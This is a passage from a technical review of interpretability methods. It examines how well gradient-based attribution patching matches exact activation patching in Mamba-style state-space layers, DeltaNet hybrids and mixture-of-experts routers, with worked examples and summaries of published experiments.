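The weight on each input depends only on its distance from t, so the layer is a convolution. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models* (Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about S4, an early state-space model. The derivative of yₜ with respect to xₛ is C Āᵗ⁻ˢ B̄, which does not depend on the input, so the gradient estimate is exact for a patch of any size at any number of positions. If Ā = 0.9 and B̄ = C = 1, raising one input by 2 raises the output ten steps later by 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.697, which equals the gradient estimate.

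### Selective recurrences

A fixed recurrence forgets at the same rate whether it has just read a name or a comma. Mamba makes the rates depend on the current token. If uₜ is the vector of all the channels' inputs at position t, then

Δₜ = softplus(w · uₜ + b), Āₜ = exp(ΔₜA), B̄ₜ = ΔₜBₜ,

and Bₜ and Cₜ are linear functions of uₜ. Here Δₜ is called the step size and has nothing to do with the effect Δ of a patch. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) keeps it positive. A is a learned negative number, so Āₜ lies between 0 and 1. A large step erases most of the state and writes the new input strongly, while a small step keeps the state and nearly ignores the input.

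Unrolling the recurrence now gives

yₜ = Σₛ≤ₜ Cₜ × [exp(AΔₛ₊₁) × … × exp(AΔₜ)] × ΔₛBₛ × xₛ.

The bracketed term is the retention, the fraction of what the layer wrote at s that remains at t. The read factor Cₜ and the write factor ΔₛBₛ also depend on the input. Muca Cirone and colleagues describe this kind of recurrence as linear in the state but not in the input.

The output is still linear in each factor separately. If a patch directly changes a single Bₛ, Cₜ or Āₜ, the first-order estimate of its effect is therefore exact up to the layer's output. The estimate becomes inexact when several factors change together or when a patch changes Āₜ through the exponential.

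A patch to the input at position s changes both what the layer writes to the state, which is the product of xₛ, Δₛ and Bₛ, and how much of the earlier state survives. If Δₛ and Bₛ were both proportional to xₛ, doubling the input would multiply the written amount by eight. The exact change would be seven times the original amount, but the gradient would predict three times. If the patch set the input to zero, the gradient would predict three times the actual decrease.

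### Retention

Suppose A = −1 and a patch raises one step size from 0.1 to 3.1. Retention over that step falls from exp(−0.1) = 0.905 to exp(−3.1) = 0.045, a change of −0.860. The slope at the start is −0.905, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.905 × 3 = −2.715. That would make retention −1.81, but retention must lie between 0 and 1.

| Change in step size | Exact change in retention | Gradient | Second-order | Ten gradients along the path |
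|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.086 | −0.090 | −0.086 | −0.087 |
| 0.1 to 3.1 | −0.860 | −2.715 | +1.357 | −0.995 |
| 3.1 to 0.1 | +0.860 | +0.135 | +0.338 | +0.737 |

For the large increase, the second-order term overshoots so far that the corrected estimate has the wrong sign. In the other direction, the curve is almost flat at the start, so the gradient accounts for only 16% of the change. An estimate that freezes the step size gives zero in every row.

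These figures are for a patch to the step size itself. Most patches change the input to softplus, and this can reverse the error. With A = −1,

exp(−softplus(z)) = 1/(1 + eᶻ),

so retention is a falling sigmoid of z = w · uₜ + b. Step sizes of 0.1 and 3.1 correspond to z = −2.25 and z = 3.05. The slope at the first point is −0.086, and multiplying it by the distance of 5.31 gives an estimate of −0.457, about half the true change instead of three times as much. In reverse the estimate is +0.228. This is the same saturation that affects a softmax margin when only one key changes.

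### Changes at many positions

A patch in an early layer usually alters a later layer's input at many positions, and the retention factors at those positions multiply. Suppose again that A = −1, and that every step size between the writing and the reading of some information changes by 0.1:

| Steps | 0.1 to 0.2, exact | 0.1 to 0.2, gradient | 0.2 to 0.1, exact | 0.2 to 0.1, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
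| 1 | −0.086 | −0.090 | +0.086 | +0.082 |
| 10 | −0.233 | −0.368 | +0.233 | +0.135 |
| 50 | −0.0067 | −0.0337 | +0.0067 | +0.0002 |

When each step size changes by 0.1, the gradient's estimate of the change in retention is within about 5% of the true value over one step. Over 50 steps, the estimate is five times too large if the step sizes increase and about thirty times too small if they decrease. Retention depends only on the sum of the step sizes, so 50 changes of 0.1 have the same effect as a single change of 5. A patch that is small at every position can therefore have a large effect on information carried across many positions.

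The absolute errors in the last row are small because little information survives 50 such steps. These errors matter more in a state that decays slowly. With A = −0.1, the same changes over 500 steps give the same numbers as the last row. At 250 steps, retention falls by 0.075, from 0.082 to 0.007, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.205.

### The convolution and the output gate

The recurrence is one part of a Mamba block, which *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes step by step. The block projects its normalized input into two branches. One passes through a short convolution over neighbouring positions, then a SiLU, then the recurrence. The other passes through a SiLU and becomes a gate that multiplies the recurrence's output. A final projection returns the result to the residual stream.

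The convolution takes a weighted sum of the current position and the three before it. It is linear and adds no error of its own, but it spreads a patch at one position over as many as four inputs to the recurrence. Each of these has its own step size, so even a patch to a single token can change several retention factors at once. (In the 370-million-parameter model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied, the weight on the farthest position is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.)

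The output gate adds another product, and the first-order estimate misses the same term as in a gated MLP. At the patched position, the part of the output that comes from the current token is a product of five input-dependent quantities: the gate, Cₜ, Δₜ, Bₜ and xₜ. If all five were proportional to the block's input, the gradient estimate for setting that input to zero would be five times the true effect on this part.

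### MambaLRP

The relevance propagation method MambaLRP addresses these products by changing the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started from gradient × input and found three places in a Mamba block where the total score changes: the SiLU, the selective recurrence and the output gate.

The derivation for the recurrence is short if we leave out the reading step. The state hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁ directly, and on xₜ both directly and through Āₜ and B̄ₜ. Adding up gradient × input for the two gives

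xₜ ∂M/∂xₜ + hₜ₋₁ ∂M/∂hₜ₋₁ = hₜ ∂M/∂hₜ + xₜ (∂M/∂Āₜ × dĀₜ/dxₜ + ∂M/∂B̄ₜ × dB̄ₜ/dxₜ).

The first term on the right is the score that arrived at hₜ. The second is a surplus or deficit that disappears only if Āₜ and B̄ₜ do not depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues handle Cₜ in the same way, after rewriting the recurrence so that the current input is part of the state.

For example, let the metric be hₜ, with A = −1, Bₜ = 1, Δₜ = xₜ = 2 and hₜ₋₁ = 1. The new state is 0.135 + 4 = 4.135, but the two scores add to 7.865.

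Freezing Āₜ, B̄ₜ and Cₜ repairs this by turning the layer into a fixed recurrence for that one input. In the example, the scores then add up to 4.135. MambaLRP also applies the Identity-rule to each SiLU, the Half-rule to the output gate and the LN-rule to normalization. The method needs one forward and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP on Mamba language models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four text classification datasets, and on Vim-S, a vision version of Mamba. They removed words or pixels in order of relevance score, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. MambaLRP had the largest area in every combination of model and dataset.

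| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-130M | ImageNet, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.078 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 0.857 | 1.217 |
| Attention-based method | 1.190 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| MambaLRP without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| MambaLRP without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| MambaLRP without the recurrence rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The attention-based method comes from *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), which treats the unrolled recurrence as a kind of attention matrix.

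Freezing the recurrence is by far the most important of the three rules. The ablation may slightly exaggerate its importance, because removing this rule also weakens the gate rule. The argument for halving at the gate assumes that the recurrence's output is already linear in its input.

A drawback of freezing is that relevance then flows only along the value path, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes. A token that matters because it makes the layer forget something else receives no relevance for that effect, just as a query receives none when the attention weights are frozen.

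### Sharing credit with the selection factors

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) assigns part of the score to the step size and the read and write factors instead of freezing them. The method compares a run on an image with a run on a reference, such as random noise, and divides up the exact difference between the outputs. For a curved function such as the exponential, it uses the average slope between the two runs, which in the retention example is −0.860/3 = −0.287 instead of −0.905. For a product of two factors, it splits the interaction term equally between them. The written amount ΔₛBₛxₛ has three factors, so each gets half of each of the two pairwise terms it belongs to and a third of the term in which all three change.

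The method carries a score back through the state to an earlier position by multiplying the midpoints of the two runs' retention factors. The scores then add up to the true difference. On VMamba-T, an image classifier that scans each picture in four directions, the median error was about one part in ten million. It was 31% for MambaLRP and 82% for gradient × input, but those methods are meant to account for the output itself rather than a difference, and constants such as biases absorb part of their scores.

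Exact totals gave only a modest advantage in ranking pixels. On 1,000 held-out images, MambaLIFT did better than MambaLRP when Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the average colour, but not when they replaced them with a blurred version of the image. The two methods also differ in their reference images and convolution settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of scoring the selection factors.

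Kakati and Puhan also say that their scores for the separate mechanisms do not estimate what an intervention would do. The earlier gated-MLP example shows why. When g goes from 1 to 3 and u from 2 to 5, their product rises by 13. The equal split gives 7 to g and 6 to u, but patching g alone raises the product by only 4, and patching u alone by only 3.

The tests of MambaLRP and MambaLIFT remove many words or pixels at once, so they do not show how well either method estimates the effect of patching a single internal activation. The rule that ranks words best could work poorly for patches that act through the step size, because it estimates their effect as zero. RelP, a later method by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, adapts their approach for patching but was tested only on transformers.

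### Edge attribution patching on Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used gradient estimates on the internal activations of a 48-layer model that performs a three-name version of the indirect object task. The prompt introduces three friends, two of them give something away, and the model must name the third, which it does correctly about 96% of the time. They scored every edge from one layer's output to a later layer's input using integrated gradients, moving all the edges together towards their corrupted values. Then they searched for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that kept accuracy at 85% or more.

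They then ran the exact search, ACDC, on this set, adding the convolution, recurrence and gate branch inside each layer as separate parts. The resulting circuit was 88% accurate on held-out prompts.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compare the estimated scores with the effects from the ACDC run in side-by-side heatmaps, but give no correlation or error. The circuit's accuracy confirms that the scores found enough of the important edges, but not how close the scores were to the exact effects or how many important edges ranked too low. A version of the method that scores each position separately selected some edges leaving layer 39 at positions before the last one, all with very low scores. Removing all of these edges lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%, so in this case low estimates did correspond to a small effect.

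Most of the findings about layer 39 come from exact interventions. Patching layer inputs one position at a time had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. Another experiment blocked the movement of information between positions in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them. In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one position forward before the recurrence stores it.

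Editing the input to layer 39's recurrence also changed the model's answer. Subtracting the average activation for one name and adding the average for another produced the new name more than 95% of the time. This is evidence that the layer represents names linearly, but the output may still respond nonlinearly to the size of the edit.

### Exact path patching

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) studied a simpler behaviour in Mamba-130M using only exact interventions. In an induction task, token B follows token A in the text, and the model should predict B when A appears again. Path patching changes an activation but lets the change travel only along chosen routes, holding the others at their original values.

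Wang and colleagues replaced the state just before the second A with the state from a text in which a different token followed the first A. Doing this in layer 17 lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2, compared with 0.7 to 2.0 in layer 20 and very little in most other layers.

They then traced where layer 17 stored the information. Patching the recurrence's input one position after B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8, while patching it at B changed the logit by no more than 0.01. The convolution gathers A and B into the following position, and the recurrence stores both there. Wang and colleagues saw the same one-position shift in the indirect object task.

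The effect of the layer 17 state hardly depended on the distance between the two As, falling only from 9.7 at 8 tokens to 8.4 at 128. Retention over that stretch must therefore be high, which suggests that the layer takes very small steps at the tokens in between. An unrelated patch that raises those step sizes could then erase the stored pair. A frozen estimate would score this erasure as zero, and the ordinary gradient could badly misestimate its size.

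*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also uses exact activation patching to find where Mamba recalls facts. None of this work compares the exact effects with the estimates from attribution patching.

### Mamba-2, gated linear attention and hybrids

Newer recurrent layers look more like attention. In the notation of *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025), Mamba-2 updates a matrix-valued state by

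Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, oₜ = Hₜqₜ,

where q, k and v play the roles of query, key and value, and γₜ is a single decay rate that depends on the input. The output is a sum of earlier values, each weighted by kₛ · qₜ and by the product of the decay rates in between. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) accordingly describes the layer as linear attention with a decay mask. Gated linear attention has the same form, with a separate decay rate for each coordinate of the key.

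Without a softmax, a first-order approximation exactly predicts the change in the layer's output when one query, key or value is patched directly, however large the patch. The saturation that hides important queries and keys in ordinary attention does not occur. The remaining error comes from the decay rates and from patches that change several factors together.

Gated DeltaNet brings back an error for keys. According to *Integral DeltaNet* (2026), it combines Mamba-2's decay with the delta rule, under which the layer removes what it had stored under a key before writing the new value. With a write strength βₜ, the update is

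Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ.

The key now appears twice in one term, so the new state is quadratic in the key. Suppose that γₜ = βₜ = 1, each value is a single number, and the old state holds 2 under the key (1, 0) and 0 under the key (0, 1). Writing the value 1 under the first key gives the state (1, 0). If a patch changes the key to (0, 1), the write gives (2, 1) instead, an exact change of (1, 1). The gradient estimate of this change is (3, −1), which has the wrong sign in the second entry. Adding the second-order term makes the estimate exact for this step, because the update has no terms above degree two in the key.

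These layers matter because current open models use them alongside attention. For example, *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes Qwen3-Next as having 48 layers that alternate runs of Gated DeltaNet blocks with gated attention blocks. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports exact ablations in two hybrids, one that interleaves Gated DeltaNet with attention and one that runs Mamba-2 and attention in parallel. Removing the recurrent path harmed next-word prediction on Wikipedia text more than removing attention did.

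*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that softmax attention does the retrieving in hybrid models, but that the recurrent layers help determine what it retrieves. A patch to a recurrent layer can therefore act by changing a later attention query. A first-order estimate of the patch's effect would then include errors from both the recurrence and a saturated softmax.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have measured how well attribution patching agrees with exact patching in recurrent layers. Zhang and Wang tested five model families, all transformers. The size of the error in recurrent layers is hard to guess from those results, because Wulff and Cangelosi found close agreement in one robot model and almost none in another.

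Wang and colleagues' pair of models would suit a first experiment. Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M are similar in size, share a tokenizer and were trained on the same text. A researcher could patch both models on induction and indirect object prompts and compare the estimates with the exact effects, using relative error as well as correlation. Exact runs are feasible for whole layers, since even the 48-layer Mamba model needs only 960 forward passes to patch every layer at every position of a 20-token prompt.

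To find where the error enters in Mamba, one could separately patch the block's input, the convolution's output, the step size, the read and write factors, the state and the gate. Lengthening the gap between the two As from 8 to 128 tokens would test whether errors grow with distance when a patch changes many step sizes.

The same runs could compare repairs, including the frozen recurrence, the second-order correction, integrated gradients and a counterpart to recomputing the softmax. For this last repair, a researcher patching one step size computes the new state at that position exactly and multiplies the change in state by the gradient at that state. In the retention example, this gives the true change of −0.860. The method requires storing the state at every position, and it would not help with patches that reach the step size from an earlier layer.

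A further test would be to compare patches to neighbouring recurrent and attention layers in a hybrid model. These layers share the same residual stream and training, which would remove most of the differences that confound comparisons between separate models.

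## Top-k routing in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a small patch can switch a token from one subnetwork to another and make the output jump. Gradients taken along the path from the original activation to the patched one miss this jump, so they may not add up to the patch's true effect, however many are used. Enough gradients do add up to the true effect for normalization, gates, softmax attention and recurrences, because these all respond continuously to a patch.

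### From router scores to the output

An MoE layer replaces a transformer block's single MLP with many MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the calculation for an input vector x in four steps:

1. The router, a single matrix W with a bias b, gives every expert a score: s = Wx + b.
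2. The layer selects the set S of the k experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax over the selected scores gives each expert in S a gate weight, wᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ∈S exp(sⱼ). All other weights are zero.
4. The selected experts process x, and the layer outputs the weighted sum y = Σᵢ∈S wᵢEᵢ(x).

Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting the top k, so the selected weights add up to less than 1. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao et al., 2026) analyses this version.

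As long as the set S stays the same, the output changes smoothly with x. If G is the gradient of the metric with respect to y, the derivative for a selected expert's score is

∂M/∂sⱼ = wⱼ G · (Eⱼ(x) − y).

This has the same form as the derivative for an attention score. The derivative is zero for an expert outside S. If the softmax instead covers all the scores, an unselected expert's score has a gradient, because raising it lowers the selected experts' weights. But in both versions the gradient omits the unselected expert's output, because the model never computes that output.

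Zhao and colleagues split the full derivative of y into one term for changes in the weights and another for changes in the selected set of experts. The set is constant except at ties, where it changes abruptly, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. Ordinary backpropagation leaves out the second term.

### A top-1 example

Suppose a layer has two experts, computes the softmax over both experts' scores, and runs only the expert with the higher score. The scores are 1.0 and 0.9, and the experts' outputs are +2 and −1. The first expert has a weight of 0.525, so the layer outputs 1.050.

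If a patch lowers the first score by 0.2, the router selects the second expert with a weight of 0.525, and the output becomes −0.525. The exact change in output is −1.575. The slope before the patch is 2 × 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.499, so the first-order estimate of the change is −0.100.

| First score lowered by | Expert used | Exact change | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | First | −0.025 | −0.025 |
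| 0.11 | Second | −1.552 | −0.055 |
| 0.2 | Second | −1.575 | −0.100 |

The gradient is accurate until the layer switches experts. If the layer had to keep the first expert, lowering that expert's score by 0.2 would change the output by −0.100, as the gradient predicts. This prediction doesn't depend on the second expert's output, so it would still be −0.100 if that output were −100 instead of −1, although the exact change would then be −53.5.

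With a softmax over only the selected expert, the weight is always 1. Switching experts then changes the output by −3, from +2 to −1, but the gradient predicts no change.

The size of a jump follows from the fact that two tied experts have equal scores and therefore equal weights. If w is that weight, the output jumps by

w(E_new − E_old).

In the example this is 0.5 × (−1 − 2) = −1.5. In a layer that runs eight experts, the expert at the cutoff has the smallest weight, at most 1/8. A single switch therefore usually matters less than in a top-1 layer, but a patch can cause switches in several later layers.

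### Distance to a switch

In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe how ties between selected and unselected experts divide the input space into regions. The layer is smooth within each region and can jump at the boundaries. They prove that ties between two experts account for nearly all of the space close to a boundary, and that a randomly drifting input almost surely leaves its region through such a tie. In a small image classifier, they moved an input across a boundary and found that the change in output did not shrink to zero as the step did. They had picked an input with a large jump, so this result does not indicate the size of a typical jump.

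*ReMoE* (2026), a paper on running MoE models with limited memory, proves that the selected set of experts stays the same if every routing probability moves by less than γ/2, where γ is the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest probabilities. In the top-1 example, the probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475, so γ/2 is 0.025. Lowering the first score by 0.05 moves both probabilities by 0.012, which is within this limit, while lowering it by 0.2 moves them by 0.050, which exceeds it.

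The gap between the scores of the last expert selected and the first one left out can be very small. Xin (*MoE Pretraining*, 2026) trained small language models and called a routing decision a near-tie if this gap was below 1% of the spread of that token's scores. Near-ties made up 2.7% of decisions in models with 8 experts per layer and 23% in models with 64, which also selected more experts per token. Xin then compared training runs that differed only in rounding. After 16 training steps, the 10% of decisions with the smallest gaps had switched 65 to 130 times as often as the rest.

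Rounding also switches experts in full-size models. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) ran the same text through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two software systems, one for generating text and one for training. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem for top-1 routing. Both papers addressed it by recording the routes during generation and reusing them in training. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this halved the divergence between the two systems' output probabilities, to near the level of a comparable model without experts.

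If rounding alone can switch this many experts, patching an activation will probably switch some too. The effect on the metric depends on how much the old and new experts' outputs differ and how later layers process the difference.

### The integral and the jumps

As before, let g(t) be the metric after a fraction t of the patch. Suppose that experts switch at the points τ₁, τ₂ and so on. Between two neighbouring switches g is smooth, so the integral of its slope gives the exact change over that stretch. Adding up the stretches leaves out what happens at the switches themselves, so the full effect is

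Δ = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt + Σⱼ [g(τⱼ⁺) − g(τⱼ⁻)],

where g(τⱼ⁻) and g(τⱼ⁺) are the values just before and just after switch j.

In the top-1 example, the output falls by 0.050 as the first score drops from 1.0 to 0.9. It jumps by −1.5 at the tie, then falls by another 0.025 as the second expert's weight grows. The integral is −0.075, and adding the jump gives a total change of −1.575.

Integrated gradients approximates only the integral, so it omits the jump in the output where the routing switches. In the example, five evenly spaced gradients give −0.080, and a thousand give −0.075. Recomputing the routing at each point doesn't help, because the gradients on either side of a switch don't determine the size of the jump.

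*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the multi-step version of Zhang and Wang's second-order correction has the same limit. With K steps, each step's curvature term is ½g″/K². If |g″| never exceeds B, the K terms add up to at most B/(2K), which goes to zero as K grows, leaving only the integral. On a smooth path, by contrast, the bound on the method's error shrinks as 1/K², so going from five steps to twenty reduces the bound by a factor of 16.

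Completeness generally requires more than continuity. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) demonstrates this with Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises although its slope is zero almost everywhere. The paper also states a version of the completeness theorem that holds for ordinary deep networks. Top-k routing doesn't meet even the continuity requirement, because it makes the function discontinuous.

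One could add the jumps back explicitly. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019), a method for explaining combinations of different kinds of models, splits the path at each discontinuity and assigns credit for each jump separately. In an MoE model, this would mean finding every switch along the path and evaluating the model on both sides of each one. Calculating the total effect of one patch this way takes more computation than running the patch.

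### Expert replacements in Qwen3.6 and Gemma4

Xu and colleagues tested how much these jumps matter in two current models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. In each layer, Qwen runs eight of 256 experts and Gemma runs eight of 128. They used 158 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and measured the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor.

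Each edit changed the experts used at the last position of the prompt. In one, two or all three of three chosen layers, it replaced a selected expert with one that the router had scored highly but not selected. The three layers otherwise kept their original experts, and all other layers selected theirs as usual.

For the gradient methods, the edited layer's output was changed gradually from its original value to its value with the replacement expert. The replacement itself therefore caused no jump, and any jump had to come from a later layer that switched experts in response.

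For 24 of the questions, they ran 32 combined replacements twice, once with later layers free to select different experts and once with those layers fixed to their original experts. In the second run, the gate weights and everything else could still change. The estimate was the second-order correction with five steps.

| | Qwen3.6, free routing | Qwen3.6, fixed routing | Gemma4, free routing | Gemma4, fixed routing |
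|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size of the exact effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Mean error of the estimate | 0.0553 | 0.00025 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Share of the five largest effects recovered | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

Holding the later experts fixed made the estimate almost exact and reduced the error on every question. The edits still had 91.2% of their average effect size in Qwen3.6 and 92.8% in Gemma4, so smaller effects alone do not explain the drop in error.

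These percentages compare only average sizes, so they can understate how much rerouting matters. For the same combined edit, the effects under free and fixed routing differed by an average of 0.058 in Qwen3.6 and 0.123 in Gemma4, or 54% and 31% of the average effect. Rerouting made some effects larger and others smaller, and these changes largely offset each other in the average. The differences are also nearly the same size as the estimate's errors under free routing, as we would expect if the estimate were predicting the fixed-routing effect in both cases.

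At least one later layer switched experts in 91.5% of the combined edits to Qwen3.6 and 83.5% of those to Gemma4. On average, 3.2 layers switched in Qwen3.6 and 2.3 in Gemma4.

With eight combined edits per question, increasing the number of steps from five to twenty barely reduced the error. It fell from 0.05692 to 0.05691 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.11515 to 0.11344 in Gemma4. If curvature had caused most of the error, the extra steps should have reduced it sharply.

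Curvature accounts for some of the error of plain attribution patching. Across the 32 combined edits, the first-order error was 0.0687 in Qwen3.6 and 0.1741 in Gemma4. The five-step correction reduced it by about 20% in Qwen3.6 and about 30% in Gemma4.

The near-zero errors under fixed routing may not carry over to other kinds of patch. An edit at the last position cannot change the keys or values at earlier positions, so it avoids some of the errors that attention can cause. Replacing one of eight experts is also a much smaller change than replacing the whole residual stream.

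### Predicting the switches

Xu and colleagues also built a correction that estimates the effect of switches without running the edited model. They run the original model once and record the router scores and the outputs of the candidate experts, including those the router did not select. They also compute the derivatives of later router scores and of the metric with respect to each layer's output.

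For a given replacement, the method estimates how the change in the edited layer's output shifts the scores at the next router, then applies the model's actual top-k rule to the shifted scores. If the rule selects a different expert, the method uses the recorded outputs to calculate how that layer's output would change. This change also shifts the scores at later routers, so the method repeats the calculation for each later layer in order.

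The method does this once with later layers free to switch, giving S_free, and once with their experts fixed, giving S_fixed. The final estimate is

Δ̂ = second-order estimate + S_free − S_fixed.

Subtracting S_fixed avoids counting the smooth part of the response twice. In the top-1 example, the free response is −1.575 and the fixed response is −0.100, so the correction is −1.475. Adding the correction to the second-order estimate of −0.100 gives the exact change. In a real model the result is approximate because the method predicts the router scores linearly and uses expert outputs from the original run.

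They compared the methods on 13 edits for each of the 158 questions. The table gives the mean error in logits, and the first column of numbers shows the error from predicting no effect.

| Model and questions | No effect | Attribution patching | Five-step second-order | With routing correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0676 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 |
| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0557 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 |
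| Qwen3.6, HLE | 0.0768 | 0.0357 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 |
| Gemma4, MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1478 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 |
| Gemma4, SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0975 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 |
| Gemma4, HLE | 0.2757 | 0.1031 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 |

The correction reduced the five-step method's error by 60% to 63% in Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% in Gemma4. The evidence is weakest for Gemma4 on HLE, where the gain was 0.0146 with a standard error of 0.0094. Xu and colleagues did not fit the correction to any measured effects, so its success supports the explanation that missed switches cause the error.

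It also improved the ranking of combined edits. In Qwen3.6, the share of the five largest effects recovered rose from 63.3% to 79.2%. In Gemma4, it rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, a gain about as large as its standard error. Both results are better than the 69.2% and 76.7% recovered by measuring each replacement exactly and adding up the effects. Replacements in different layers therefore interact, so even exact measurements of single edits do not fully predict their combined effect.

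The method is too slow to replace exact runs. For 32 edits to Qwen3.6 on one prompt, preparing the correction took 67 seconds and computing the second-order estimates took another 44, while running all 32 edits exactly took 2.3 seconds. In Gemma4 these times were 69, 11 and 2.1 seconds. Testing more edits would not make the method faster than exact runs, because each second-order estimate takes longer than an exact run. For now, the correction is more useful for explaining errors than for saving computation.

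The correction's advantage was also smaller at lower numerical precision. The main experiments used 32-bit numbers, while many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In earlier BF16 measurements on MMLU-Pro, the correction reduced the error from 0.1281 to 0.1199 (6%) in Qwen3.6 and from 0.1631 to 0.1396 (14%) in Gemma4. Ma and colleagues found that rounding alone can change which experts the router selects. Rounding also limits how precisely one can measure a small change in a logit, and Xu and colleagues did not measure these two effects separately.

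### Continuous routers

Another fix is to change the router so that the output no longer jumps. Tran Huu and colleagues also include unselected experts whose scores are within a small distance of the cutoff. Such an expert's weight rises gradually from zero at the edge of this band to its full value when its score ties with a selected expert's, so the two already contribute equally when one overtakes the other.

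Smoothing the routing lowered a small language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.52 to 34.35 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, but the model used an average of 2.5 experts per token instead of 2. Phasing out the smoothing during training and returning to exactly two experts still gave a perplexity of 34.62, but that model's output again jumps when the selected experts change.

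*ReMoE* (2024, unrelated to the 2026 paper of the same name) replaces the top-k rule with a ReLU. An expert is active if its routing value is above zero, so its weight is zero when it switches on or off.

Neither design guarantees an accurate gradient. Smoothing turns the jump into a steep slope within a narrow band, but a gradient taken outside the band still misses it. With a ReLU, an inactive expert's weight stays at zero until its routing value rises above zero, which is ordinary saturation. In both designs, however, integrated gradients can now recover the effect if enough integration points fall in the steep part.

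Zhao and colleagues keep the discrete choice but change the backward pass used in training. Their method randomly samples a set of k experts, favoring those with higher scores, and uses each expert's probability of selection as a differentiable stand-in for the choice. This gives the router a training signal about the selection itself. Because the probabilities describe an average over many possible sets, while a patch to a trained model either changes the selected set or leaves it the same, the method is not designed to estimate a patch's effect.

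### Integrated gradients on OLMoE

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured the missing jumps in another way. It divided the logit of each token generated by OLMoE-1B-7B among the input tokens, using integrated gradients from all-zero token vectors to the real ones. The completeness residual is the percentage of the logit's change that the input tokens' scores don't account for.

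Nguyen computed the residual for 60 questions in two ways. In one, the model recomputed its routing at every point on the path. In the other, it reused the experts selected for the real input and let only their gate weights change.

| Steps | Median residual, routing recomputed | Median residual, experts frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing the experts lowered the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200 steps. With recomputed routing, the residual did not fall steadily as the number of steps increased, since it had been 56% at 20 steps.

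The jump explanation only partly fits these results. If missed jumps were the whole problem, the recomputed residual should settle at a fixed level and the frozen one should approach zero. Neither had happened by 200 steps, so the sums had probably not converged. Normalization may be one reason, because the path begins at zero vectors, where the normalized output changes almost as abruptly as at a jump. The model also ran in BF16. Short tests on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral-8x7B gave similarly messy results, although Nguyen reports that the two versions separate clearly in some other MoE architectures.

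The rankings were useful despite the large residuals. Nguyen removed or restored input tokens in order of their scores, and the integrated-gradients ranking did better than random orders for 91% of generated tokens in the removal test and 78% in the restoration test. Random order is an easy baseline to beat, but the size of the residual was also only weakly related to how well a ranking did.

### Fixed and free routes answer different questions

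Freezing the routes makes gradient estimates more accurate partly because it changes what they estimate, from a patch's effect on the model as it normally runs to the effect the patch would have if every token had to keep its experts. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that the drop in error does not measure how much of a patch's effect passes through routing.

The effect of removing an expert depends on what replaces it. In the top-1 example, removing the first expert and putting nothing in its place changes the output from 1.050 to 0, a change of −1.050. If the second expert takes over with its own weight of 0.475, the change is −1.525. If its weight then rises to 1, so that the weights again add up to 1, the change is −2.050. All three are exact effects of different interventions, so an estimate can be judged against only one of them.

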